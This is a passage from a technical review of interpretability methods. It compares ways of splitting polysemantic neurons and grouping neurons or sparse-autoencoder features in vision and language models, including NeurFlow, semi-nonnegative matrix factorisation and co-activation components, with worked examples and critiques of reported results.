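If A is at 0.9 of its maximum, B at 0.8 and C at 0.01, the cat-face group scores 0.85 and the car-front group 0.09. A's activation is the same in both calculations, so the scores differ because B is strongly active and C is almost inactive. A single inactive neuron can pull a group's score close to 0, so in practice the method uses only the five neurons nearest the group's centre.

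Because the patches come from one class, the semantic groups show only the meanings a polysemantic neuron has within that class. If the class is "tabby cat", few of the photographs will contain a car, and the method may split neuron 55 into cat faces and cat legs without finding its response to cars. To find all of a neuron's meanings, one would have to run the method on many classes or pool their photographs.

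### What NeurFlow's experiments test

*NeurFlow* tests its method on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and most of the tests concern the core neurons. It compares core neurons with random sets of the same size 15,000 times per layer. In every layer, removing the core neurons changed the target's top patches more on average than removing a random set, and only a few random sets had a larger effect. In layer 5a of GoogLeNet, disabling the core neurons reduced accuracy to nearly 0, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

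A harder comparison replaced the random neurons with the 16 that had the largest weights to the target. Across 100 target neurons, removing the core neurons left fewer of the original top patches in place than removing these 16 did. The difference was 8.2 percentage points in ResNet-50 and 1.3 in GoogLeNet, which is about four of the 50 patches per neuron in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. The choice of 50 patches doesn't seem to matter much for finding core neurons, since at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average with anywhere from 30 to 190 patches.

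These results show that the method finds influential neurons. They provide little evidence about whether it splits them correctly, since the same 16 neurons would be just as influential if the clustering divided their patches badly.

The most direct evidence for the groups is a case study of the class "bee" in ResNet-50. In one late layer, the method found groups of neurons for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Many images that the network wrongly classified as bees scored highly on petals or green backgrounds. Disabling all the neurons in either group changed the prediction from "bee" to another class, while disabling random neurons made almost no difference. The images whose bee score fell most showed the feature the disabled group was supposed to represent.

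However, disabling a polysemantic neuron removes its responses to all its concepts. If some petal neurons also respond to bees, part of the effect could come from losing the bee response. Disabling a neuron only on patches that match its petal cluster would better isolate the effect of losing the petal response.

### Checking the label of each cluster

After splitting a neuron, a program must still name the parts, and a name can be wrong even if the split is right. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each name by generating new pictures of the concept it describes.

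They first exclude neurons without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least 10 times the median. For each remaining neuron, they take the top 20 images, crop them to the region of strongest activation, and cluster the crops. They then use CLIP to choose the two best-matching labels for each cluster from a fixed list. To test each label, they generate images of it and measure the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the neuron more than 99% of real images do. For example, neuron 162 in ResNet-18 received the labels "curly dense coat", with an activation rate of 98%, and "small round beards", with a rate of 26%, so the second label is probably wrong.

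The method discards labels that score below the average. In ResNet-50, the remaining labels had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. This comparison favors the new method, because dropping the worst labels raises the average. Without the verification step, its mean was 72.9%, which is probably the fairer figure and still a clear improvement.

Clustering made a smaller difference. When Ji and colleagues left out only this step, the mean fell 4.8 points to 81.5%. That is plausible if most neurons that passed the first filter have one dominant concept, or if one label often describes several clusters reasonably well.

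Verification catches wrong labels but not needless splits. If the method divided a neuron's dog images into two clusters, "dog" would pass the test for both. The test also depends on the image generator. For a network trained on satellite pictures, which the generator draws poorly, the mean activation rate fell to 75.5%.

### Clusters within a language-model neuron

Language models also have polysemantic neurons, and K-means, a simple clustering method, does surprisingly well at splitting them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared it with transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active units, or features, out of many.

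They picked 50 random neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and collected each neuron's strongest positive activations, up to 4,096 per neuron, from a million tokens of text. They used k-means to divide these into 16 clusters according to which other neurons in the layer were active at the same time. For the transcoders, they assigned each activation to the most active feature among those closest to the neuron.

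A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the clusters in two tests. In the first, it saw ten passages from each of two clusters of the same neuron and had to decide which cluster a new passage came from. In the second, it saw passages that strongly activated the four neurons closest to each cluster, excluding the neuron under study, and again had to decide which cluster a passage came from. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

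| Method | Accuracy with the cluster's own passages | Accuracy with other neurons' passages |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.933 ± 0.006 | 0.764 ± 0.027 |
| Plain transcoder | 0.937 ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.030 |
| Transcoder that starts from the neurons' weights | 0.918 ± 0.008 | 0.629 ± 0.031 |
| Transcoder with 16 features tied to each neuron | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.598 ± 0.033 |
| Transcoder with features pulled towards sets of four neurons | 0.927 ± 0.008 | 0.657 ± 0.030 |
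| Gemma Scope, fewer active features | 0.870 ± 0.016 | 0.694 ± 0.035 |
| Gemma Scope, more active features | 0.793 ± 0.019 | 0.645 ± 0.040 |

(Gemma Scope is a public collection of transcoders for the Gemma models. The figures after ± are standard errors.)

K-means was about as good as the plain transcoder on both tests. Its lead of 0.033 on the test with other neurons' passages is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.04. On that test, it did clearly better than the three transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski had designed or initialised to stay close to the neurons, a result that surprised them. The test may favour K-means, though, because K-means forms its clusters from other neurons' activations and the test is also about other neurons.

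The second test's success matters more for grouping neurons, because it shows that different meanings of a polysemantic neuron tend to come with different co-active neurons. Co-activation can therefore help to split a neuron as well as to group it with others. But the accuracy of 76% is well below the 93% the judge achieved with the cluster's own passages, so four neighbouring neurons often don't identify the meaning.

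In one of their examples, three neurons in layer 22 fire on the Russian word for "red" when the model has to translate it. Neuron 5039 also responds to "transparent", neuron 7405 to colours in general, and neuron 10102 to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder feature that fires on "red" writes to the model in a direction close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with 5039 and 7405 contributing most. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this single case as weak evidence that the model represents "red" through a combination of neurons.

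### How many concepts does a neuron have?

How many concepts the method finds for a neuron depends partly on the distance threshold, which sets how far apart two clusters must be to count as different concepts. Neuron 1 in the layer that O'Mahony and colleagues studied responds to underwater scenes. With a threshold of 15, the method found two clusters, one for general scenes such as coral and one for scuba divers. With a higher threshold, the two merged into one. Both results are reasonable, and O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may be better to think of concepts as varying continuously. Activations also differ in size between layers, so a user has to tune the threshold for each layer.

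*NeurFlow* avoids a distance threshold by using the silhouette score. For one patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. The method tries every number of clusters from 2 up to a maximum and keeps the number with the highest average score. The score doesn't exist for a single cluster, so every neuron gets split, even one that responds only to coral. If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 11, the score is 0.09, but the method still accepts the split if no other number of clusters scores higher. A real division between cats and cars might have $a = 10$ and $b = 30$, for a score of 0.67. Leaving a neuron whole when its best score is low would prevent many needless splits, although the user would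 have to choose a minimum score.

Fixing the number of clusters in advance has the same drawback. Splitting every neuron in two, as Dreyer and colleagues do by default, divides neurons that respond to one concept and leaves those that respond to three partly mixed. But they also measure how far apart the two clusters are, which helps identify the neurons worth splitting.

The number of top images also matters, because a small set may not include a rare concept. Suppose one of a neuron's concepts accounts for 5% of its strong responses. A random sample of 20 such responses would miss it 36% of the time, a sample of 50 would miss it 8% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1% of the time. But even with 100 images, a rule that drops clusters of fewer than five images would discard the concept 44% of the time.

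Splitting a neuron's patches into too many clusters usually harms the grouping less than splitting them into too few. If *NeurFlow* divides a neuron's cat patches into tabby and Siamese cats, the two averages should still be close, and the next clustering step can put them in the same group. It is unclear how often this would happen, since the method's description gives no cut-off for that step. If cats and cars stay in one cluster, their average lies between the two. For example, with cats at (10, 0) and cars at (0, 10), an equal mixture is at (5, 5), 7.1 away from both. The mixed cluster may then match neither the cat clusters nor the car clusters of other neurons, and no later step can divide it.

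## How are neurons grouped in language models?

A neuron in a language model has no activation map, but its row of activations, one per token, can do the same job, because two neurons that fire in the same documents may still fire on different words. Take an invented pair, one neuron for cars and one for roads:

| | The | car | left | the | wet | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car neuron | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
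| Road neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Ranking whole documents by each neuron's largest activation could put this sentence on both neurons' lists. Comparing the neurons token by token separates them, because no token activates both.

A token marks a position more precisely than a cell of a 7 × 7 map does, but a neuron's activation at that token can still depend on distant words. Attention layers in transformers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a road neuron could fire on the word "it" two sentences after the road was first mentioned.

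Arora and colleagues studied how language models choose between singular and plural verbs. In "The secretaries near the cars", information about the plural subject has to reach the last word before the model can continue with "have" rather than "has". They sort the neurons involved by the token on which each one fires, including the subject, the preposition after it and the last noun. Two neurons that both track whether the subject is plural could therefore fire on different words, and a method that only groups neurons firing on the same token would separate them.

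### Correlation over tokens

NeuroX already correlates neurons' activations across tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) does much the same for neurons that affect the prediction of rare words, and its distance measure also ignores the sign of the correlation.

Ignoring the sign is risky in a language model because a neuron's negative activations can have their own meaning. For example, Arora and colleagues list neuron 11158 in layer 30, which is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. If the sign were ignored, a neuron that is negative on "it" and positive on those Russian words would count as its near-duplicate.

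*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) assigns neurons to semantic roles, such as the doer of an action, and then uses correlation to check the grouping. It compares correlations between neurons with the same role to correlations between neurons with different roles. This check works for any grouping, but it requires labels to compare the grouping with.

### Factorising the activations

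Pairwise correlation gives each pair of neurons a single score, even if they work together for one concept and separately for others. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, avoid this by looking for all the groups in a layer at once and letting a neuron belong to several. (The version published in 2026 has the title *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.)

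They record a layer's MLP activations in a table $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, which they call an MLP feature. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of every feature in one token. If $z_i$ is the $i$th column of $Z$, the activations for token $t$ are approximately

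$$a_t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

The method is called *semi*-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because the amounts in $Y$ can't be negative but the weights in $Z$ can. The weights can be negative because a neuron's activation may be negative whenever a concept such as Monday appears, while the amount of that concept in a text can't be less than zero. The restriction on $Y$ also stops the method from adding a feature to one token and subtracting it from another, which tends to make the features easier to interpret.

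The algorithm starts with random numbers and alternates between two updates, each of which reduces the squared difference between $A$ and $ZY$. With $Y$ fixed, finding $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$Z \leftarrow AY^\top (YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With $Z$ fixed, the algorithm rescales every entry of $Y$:

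$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\, Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\, Y}}.$$

Here $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a table, $[X]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and $\odot$, the division and the square root work entry by entry. An entry of $Y$ grows if the feature matches the token's activations better than it matches their current approximation, and shrinks if it matches them worse. Because the multiplier is never negative, the entry stays nonnegative.

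At every training step, the algorithm also keeps only the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, so each group contains at most 143 neurons. For GPT-2 Small, which has much narrower layers, Shafran and colleagues keep 5%.

### Four neurons and two concepts

Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents two concepts, Monday and Friday. The Monday feature gives the neurons weights of (2, 1, 0, 0), and the Friday feature gives them (0, 1, 2, −1). Neuron 2 belongs to both. If the word "workweek" contains one unit of each feature and "teapot" contains neither, the activations are:

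| | "Monday" | "Friday" | "workweek" | "teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Amount of Monday* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Amount of Friday* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows are $A$ and the last two are $Y$. On "workweek", for example, neuron 2 gets 1 from each feature, for a total of 2.

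Suppose $Z$ is already right, but the algorithm starts with one unit of each feature for the token "Monday". Applying the second update once changes the amounts from (1, 1) to (1.29, 0.53), and applying it again changes them to (1.54, 0.36). The amounts approach the correct answer, (2, 0).

Correlation clustering would group these neurons differently. Neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.82 with neuron 1 and only 0.30 with neuron 3, so it would join neuron 1, and the Friday group would lose a member. NeuroX would put neurons 3 and 4 together, despite their correlation of −1.

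Factorisation can't separate concepts that always appear on the same tokens in the same proportions, which is the token-level version of the cars and roads problem. If the text in the example contained "workweek" but neither "Monday" nor "Friday", the four neurons would always be active in the same proportions, and one feature would fit them perfectly.

The answer also isn't unique. Weights of (2, 0, −2, 1) and (0, 1, 2, −1), with suitable nonnegative amounts, reproduce the same activations exactly, but neuron 2 belongs to only one feature. This answer uses six nonzero weights, compared with five in the original. Limiting the size of each group rules out many such alternatives, but doesn't guarantee that only one answer remains. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the starting values and got similar average scores. This suggests that the choice has little effect on average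 quality, but it doesn't show that the three found the same groups.

### Do the features detect concepts?

For their main experiments, Shafran and colleagues took 20 concepts from a public catalogue of SAE features and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write ten sentences for each. They factorised the activations on these 200 sentences with $k$ between 100 and 400. GPT-4o-mini then described each feature based on the tokens with the largest amounts of it in $Y$, and wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five on unrelated topics.

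The test compares the feature with the activations on every token of a sentence, using cosine similarity, and keeps the highest value. If $\bar a_{\text{activating}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neutral}}$ are the averages of these values over the two sets of sentences, the score is

$$S_{CD} = \log \frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

In the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, over 75% of the features scored above 0. A feature with an irrelevant description would score above 0 about half the time, so the average scores are more informative. In Llama, they ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. If the score uses a natural logarithm, a typical feature matched its own concept about 20 times as strongly as neutral text in the first layer, but only 1.6 times as strongly in the last.

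SNMF scored about as well as public SAEs or better. This comparison may favour SNMF a little, since its features come from short sentences written to express clear concepts, much like the test sentences. SNMF also scored clearly better than SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences, but that is weak evidence about SAEs in general. SAEs normally train on far more text, and Shafran and colleagues report that theirs were unstable with so little data.

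### Steering with a group of neurons

Detection shows that a group responds to a concept, but the neurons might have little effect on what the model writes. To find out, Shafran and colleagues steered the model with each feature. They multiplied its weights by the MLP's output matrix $W_V$, which gives the direction that the group adds to the model's internal state:

$$f_i = W_V z_i.$$

They gave the model the opening "I think that" and amplified the feature at seven strengths in both directions, since some features suppress their concept. GPT-4o-mini rated eight continuations per setting from 0 to 2, once for how well they expressed the concept and once for fluency. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting.

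On this score, SNMF beat both kinds of SAE in every Llama and Gemma layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts a model's average activations on neutral sentences from its average on sentences about the concept. SNMF did this even though it finds its features without labels, while difference-in-means needs 72 sentences of each kind for every concept.

The absolute effects were small, though. The table gives SNMF's average scores in Llama for groups of different sizes.

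| Layer | Largest 1% of weights | Largest 5% | Largest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Even the best average score, 0.45, is low. A perfectly fluent text would get it with a concept rating of about 0.25 out of 2. Scores also varied widely between features, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in the layer with that average, so a minority must steer much better than the rest.

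Steering worked best with the smallest groups (1%) in every layer, which suggests that the neurons with small weights mostly add noise. In Shafran and colleagues' results, groups of 10% had slightly higher detection scores in four of the six layers tested, which doesn't support their conclusion that 1% is also best for detection.

For later layers, the descriptions are based on the words that a feature promotes or suppresses most, rather than on the texts that activate it. The steering test therefore partly checks whether a feature that promotes certain words leads to text about those words. This inflates the scores of SAE features too, so it affects the ranking less than the scores themselves.

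### What do the weekdays share?

The days of the week are a hard case for any grouping method. Monday and Tuesday are different concepts, but they appear in similar sentences and play the same grammatical role. Shafran and colleagues factorised GPT-2 Small's activations on 200 sentences about units of time, and found a feature for each day. They then counted the top neurons that each pair of features had in common. If $T_i$ is the set of neurons with the largest weights in feature $i$, the count is

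$$M_{ij} = |T_i \cap T_j|.$$

All seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons and had little overlap with randomly chosen features. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, and the weekdays also had extra neurons in common. Each day also had some neurons that it shared with no other day.

To test what these sets do, Shafran and colleagues amplified them separately in GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the model, after the words "I think that". They measured the change in the logit of each day's name, the score that a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Amplifying the core raised all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. The exclusive neurons had very different effects:

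| Exclusive neurons for | Change for that day | Average change for the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Adding $x$ to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to a token with an unchanged logit by $e^x$. Tuesday's neurons barely raise the logit of "Tuesday", but they lower that of "Monday" by 3.3. Together, these changes multiply the probability of "Tuesday" relative to "Monday" by about 45. Some of the separation between related concepts therefore comes from suppressing the alternatives. The separation isn't perfect, since Saturday's neurons also raise the logit of "Sunday" by 0.7, and Thursday's raise that of "Wednesday" by 0.6.

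This is good evidence that the exclusive neurons distinguish the days. The evidence that the core means "weekday" is weaker because the measurements cover only the names of days. If amplifying the core also promoted "January" or "yesterday", a broader label would fit better.

A method that puts each neuron in only one group can't represent this arrangement. It could put the core in its own group, which would leave "Monday" with only the neurons that distinguish it from other days. Or it could put all the neurons in one group and lose the distinction between the days. Splitting each core neuron's responses by day, as *NeurFlow* might, would let the neuron join seven groups but hide that it responds to all seven days in the same way.

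### Merging fine concepts into broad ones

NeuroCartography starts with coarse groups and splits them. Shafran and colleagues go in the other direction by factorising the features themselves. If $Z_0$ contains the features from the first factorisation, a second one with a smaller $k$ gives

$$Z_0 \approx Z_1 Y_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A \approx Z_1 Y_1 Y_0.$$

Each fine feature is approximately a weighted sum of broad ones, and $Y_1$ contains the weights. For the time sentences, they reduced the number of features from 400 to 200, 100 and then 50, and adjusted all the tables together to fit the original activations. The features for individual days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, which then merged into "day of week". Unlike NeuroCartography, this procedure keeps every level, so a user can choose between "Friday" and "day of week" afterwards.

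To check that such hierarchies aren't limited to weekdays, Shafran and colleagues built a set of 873 sentences about objects and their parts, such as cars and tyres. They factorised the activations into 500 fine features and then into 200 broad ones, and linked each broad feature to the fine features that contributed most to it. For every feature, they found the tokens whose logits rose most when they amplified it. In Llama, 46% of the fine features' top 10 tokens were also among the broad feature's top 50, compared with 5% for randomly paired features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. The fine features under one broad feature shared almost no top tokens with each other.

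They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and isn't a product of the factorisation, but it seems weaker than that. The method constructs broad features so that sums of them resemble the fine ones, and features with similar weights tend to promote similar tokens whatever the data. Random pairs lack this resemblance. Running the same procedure on shuffled activations would have been a fairer comparison.

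### Clusters of tokens

Refinement in a language model can also mean dividing tokens rather than neurons. In one experiment, recursive k-means sorted a million token activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two over five rounds, producing 2,048. One of the first 64 contained mostly nouns, and two rounds of splitting separated it into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. A cluster of verbs split less sensibly, with "is", "was" and "are" in both of the resulting clusters.

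K-means groups the token columns of the table $A$ but not the neuron rows. It therefore finds sets of tokens that the model represents similarly, but doesn't identify which neurons are responsible. It also assigns each token to exactly one cluster, whereas $Y$ can represent "workweek" as partly Monday and partly Friday.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine clustering with a finer description of each cluster. Their method divides the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, into up to 32,000 regions. Within region $k$, it describes an activation by its offset from the region's centre $\mu_k$:

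$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z_k,$$

where $W_k$ contains ten directions specific to that region. One region in Llama covers the word "National", and its directions separate the contexts in which the word appears. Another covers films, and its directions separate genres. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually steered the model better than SAE features did. These regions aren't neuron groups either, but the method handled 100 million activations, so it shows that a coarse-and-fine description is practical at a scale that SNMF has yet to reach.

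### How many features, and from how much text?

SNMF users must choose the number of features, $k$, which affects how finely the method divides concepts. If $k$ is too small, a single feature covers all seven days of the week. Detection scores mostly rose as $k$ increased from 100 to 400, but they fell in layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because the sentences contained fewer than 400 distinct concepts at that layer. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 features, while public SAEs have tens of thousands.

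The small datasets limit the results more. If a sentence averages 20 tokens, 200 sentences give only 4,000 columns, or ten tokens per feature at $k = 400$. A feature for "Friday" could then reflect a few particular sentences as much as the concept. The detection test partly guards against this by using fresh sentences, but SNMF still can't find a group for chess if no sentence in the dataset mentions it. It also can't show that a "Friday" neuron does nothing else, since the dataset may not include the neuron's other uses.

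### Groups that span layers

SNMF also works on one layer at a time, but some groups span several layers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer, so factorising any one layer would find at most one of them.

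Their method groups neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, rather than neurons that are merely active together. For each of 10 million prompts, it scores neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token by

$$a_{\ell j} = \left| h_{\ell j}\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_{\ell j}} \right|,$$

where $h_{\ell j}$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and the prediction is sensitive to it. The method keeps the top five neurons in each layer and links two neurons if they appear together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm called Leiden then finds densely linked groups.

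Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if at least one layer has a group of neurons that meets two conditions. Removing the group must substantially change the model's prediction, and keeping the group while removing almost all the layer's other neurons must preserve the prediction. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of new prompts.

In a smaller run on a million prompts, they compared this score with plain activation. Groups based on influence explained 9.9% of prompts, and groups based only on activation explained 2.5% to 2.7%. After neurons were shuffled between the influence-based groups, those groups explained 2.9%. This is a serious warning for co-activation methods, but it doesn't show that co-activation finds nothing. The shuffled groups were a demanding baseline because they still consisted of influential neurons. Picking the five most active neurons per layer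 also discards the activations of all the other neurons and how they vary together, which is most of what SNMF uses.

Leiden puts each neuron in only one group, a limitation that SNMF avoids. Shilov and colleagues partly work around this by running Leiden at six levels of detail and pooling the results, which raised coverage from 5.7% for the best single level to 10.3%. Some of that gain probably comes from having more group sizes to choose from. Pooling still can't recover every overlap. For example, if the seven weekdays shared a core set of neurons, no single level could include both the core with Monday's neurons and the core with Tuesday's as separate groups.

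## Does co-activation also group the features of sparse autoencoders?

Co-activation does group sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for some concepts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked SAE features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B that were active on the same tokens. They could make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria by switching off one of the resulting groups and amplifying another. The same approach mostly failed for other tasks, such as making the model give a verb's antonym.

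### Why SAE features still need grouping

Even if every SAE feature responded to only one concept, one concept could have many features. A standard SAE covers one layer, so a concept that a model represents in 20 layers has separate features in 20 SAEs. Within a layer, a feature can also split into several in a larger SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports one feature for San Francisco in an SAE with a million features, two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in an SAE with 34 million.

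*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related problem called absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs where more specialised features do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found an example in Gemma 2 2B. One feature responds to tokens with an "s" near the start, but it misses 682 of the test tokens that begin with "s". On 306 of those, a feature for the letters "st" fires instead.

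Co-activation can't easily fix either problem, because the features that need grouping tend not to fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting as a division of the general feature's inputs among specific features that never fire together. With absorption, how often the general and specific features fire together depends on how many features are active at once. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, Zhang and colleagues found that when a more specific feature for a letter fired, the letter's general feature also fired 41% of the time with 40 active features per token and 91% of the time with 160.

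Evidence other than co-activation may work better for grouping split features. Each SAE feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that features with similar directions usually have related meanings. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), combining similar features steers a model better than selecting features by statistics alone. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) arranges 36,864 features of a small language model by the similarity of their written descriptions. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups features that repeatedly play the same role in different circuits.

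Co-activation is better suited to connecting a concept's features across layers, which is how Deng and colleagues use it.

### Linking features across layers

The method analyses one prompt at a time. One of the prompts gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ends with "The capital city of China is". For each token, the method finds the five most active of the 16,384 SAE features in every layer, and it keeps any feature that makes this list at least once. It then compares every kept feature with every kept feature in the next layer. Let $\Phi_\ell[:,i]$ be the activations of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, with one number per token. The method links features $i$ and $j$ if

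$$\rho\big(\Phi_\ell[:,i],\; \Phi_{\ell+1}[:,j]\big) > 0.9,$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. Next, it drops every feature that is active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus, using frequencies from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. The remaining features form connected components, which are sets of features joined by chains of links.

The prompt about China has roughly 32 tokens, counting words and full stops. Suppose one feature in layer 10 and one in layer 11 both fire only on "China". Their correlation is 1, so the method links them. Suppose another feature in layer 11 responds to countries in general and fires equally on "Peru", "Korea", "Arabia" and "China". Its correlation with the China feature in layer 10 is 0.48, so the method doesn't link them. If the prompt left out the three example countries, the general feature would also fire only on "China",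 and the method would link it too.

Some components span most of the network, and the one for China runs through nearly all the layers. Eight of the ten country components that Deng and colleagues found begin in the first layer, while components for relations such as "capital city" lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. Because links join only adjacent layers, a concept would split into two components if none of its features ranked in the top five in an intermediate layer.

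### What the density filter removes

Correlation within a prompt gives coarse groups of features. This method refines them with a density filter, which splits the groups by deleting features that fire more than 1% of the time, as these are too general to belong to one concept.

Suppose a China feature in layer 20 and a capital-city feature in layer 22 both fire only on the last token, where the model has to combine the two. The method can't link them directly because their layers aren't adjacent. But a general-purpose feature in layer 21 that also fires only on that token would link to both and merge their components. If that feature is active on 5% of ordinary text, the filter deletes it and the components separate.

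NeuroCartography's second stage splits groups by comparing pairs of neurons. This filter instead tests each feature on its own, using evidence from outside the prompt, so it can't separate two specific features that fire on the same tokens, even if their concepts are very different.

Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for removing common features. They looked for pairs in which at least 70% of one feature's tokens also activate a broader feature, and tested whether the first was a kind of the second, as Reuters is a kind of news media. That was true of 70% of pairs when the broader feature fired on under 1% of tokens, 32% when it fired on 1% to 10%, and only 3% when it fired on more than 10%. (They measured these frequencies on a list of tokens rather than running text, so the 1% isn't exactly the same limit.)

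A fixed limit won't suit every SAE, though. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types of SAE, all with 32 features active per token. The median feature fired on 0.24%, 0.43% or 1.10% of tokens, depending on the type. A 1% limit would delete more than half the features of the type with the 1.10% median.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that frequently active features, the kind Deng and colleagues deleted, often have a function in the model. Deng and colleagues saw signs of this too, when ablating such features made the model's text incoherent. Their components are easier to interpret partly because they leave out some of what the model needs.

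Deng and colleagues don't compare steering with and without the filter. They did skip the filter in a small test on transcoders, where steering succeeded only 27% of the time. But they also lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7, so the result doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

### Changing the model's answers

Deng and colleagues tested their components on three tasks, each of which combines a concept with a relation. In the first, Gemma 2 2B has to name the capital, currency or main language of each of ten countries. In the second, it has to translate eleven English words into Spanish, French or German. In the third, it has to give a synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter for each of eight verbs. The model answers all these questions correctly without intervention.

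To steer the concept from China to Nigeria, they ablated the China component and raised the features in the Nigeria component to a set fraction of their highest recorded activation. The steering succeeded if the model answered "Abuja" when asked for the capital of China. Steering the relation from capital to currency should produce "Yuan", and steering both should produce "Naira". The table shows the average success rates.

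| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the three scores for countries were 93%, 97% and 92%. A model unaffected by the steering would score about 4% on the concept test, because a few of the countries share a currency or a language.

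If concept and relation steering worked independently, steering both would succeed about 89% of the time for countries and 74% for translation. The actual rates were 90% and 64%, so the two interventions seem to interfere with each other in translation.

All these rates are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the best results on the same questions. For country concepts, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.25 cut the success rate from 96% to 22%.

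They also repeated the country test with single features, choosing for each concept or relation the feature whose ablation changed the model's predictions most. Success was 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole components. Whole components therefore work better, but one well-chosen feature is enough in most cases. The comparison doesn't show that co-activation is the best way to choose a group. Amplifying the ten most influential features, whether or not they fire together, might work just as well.

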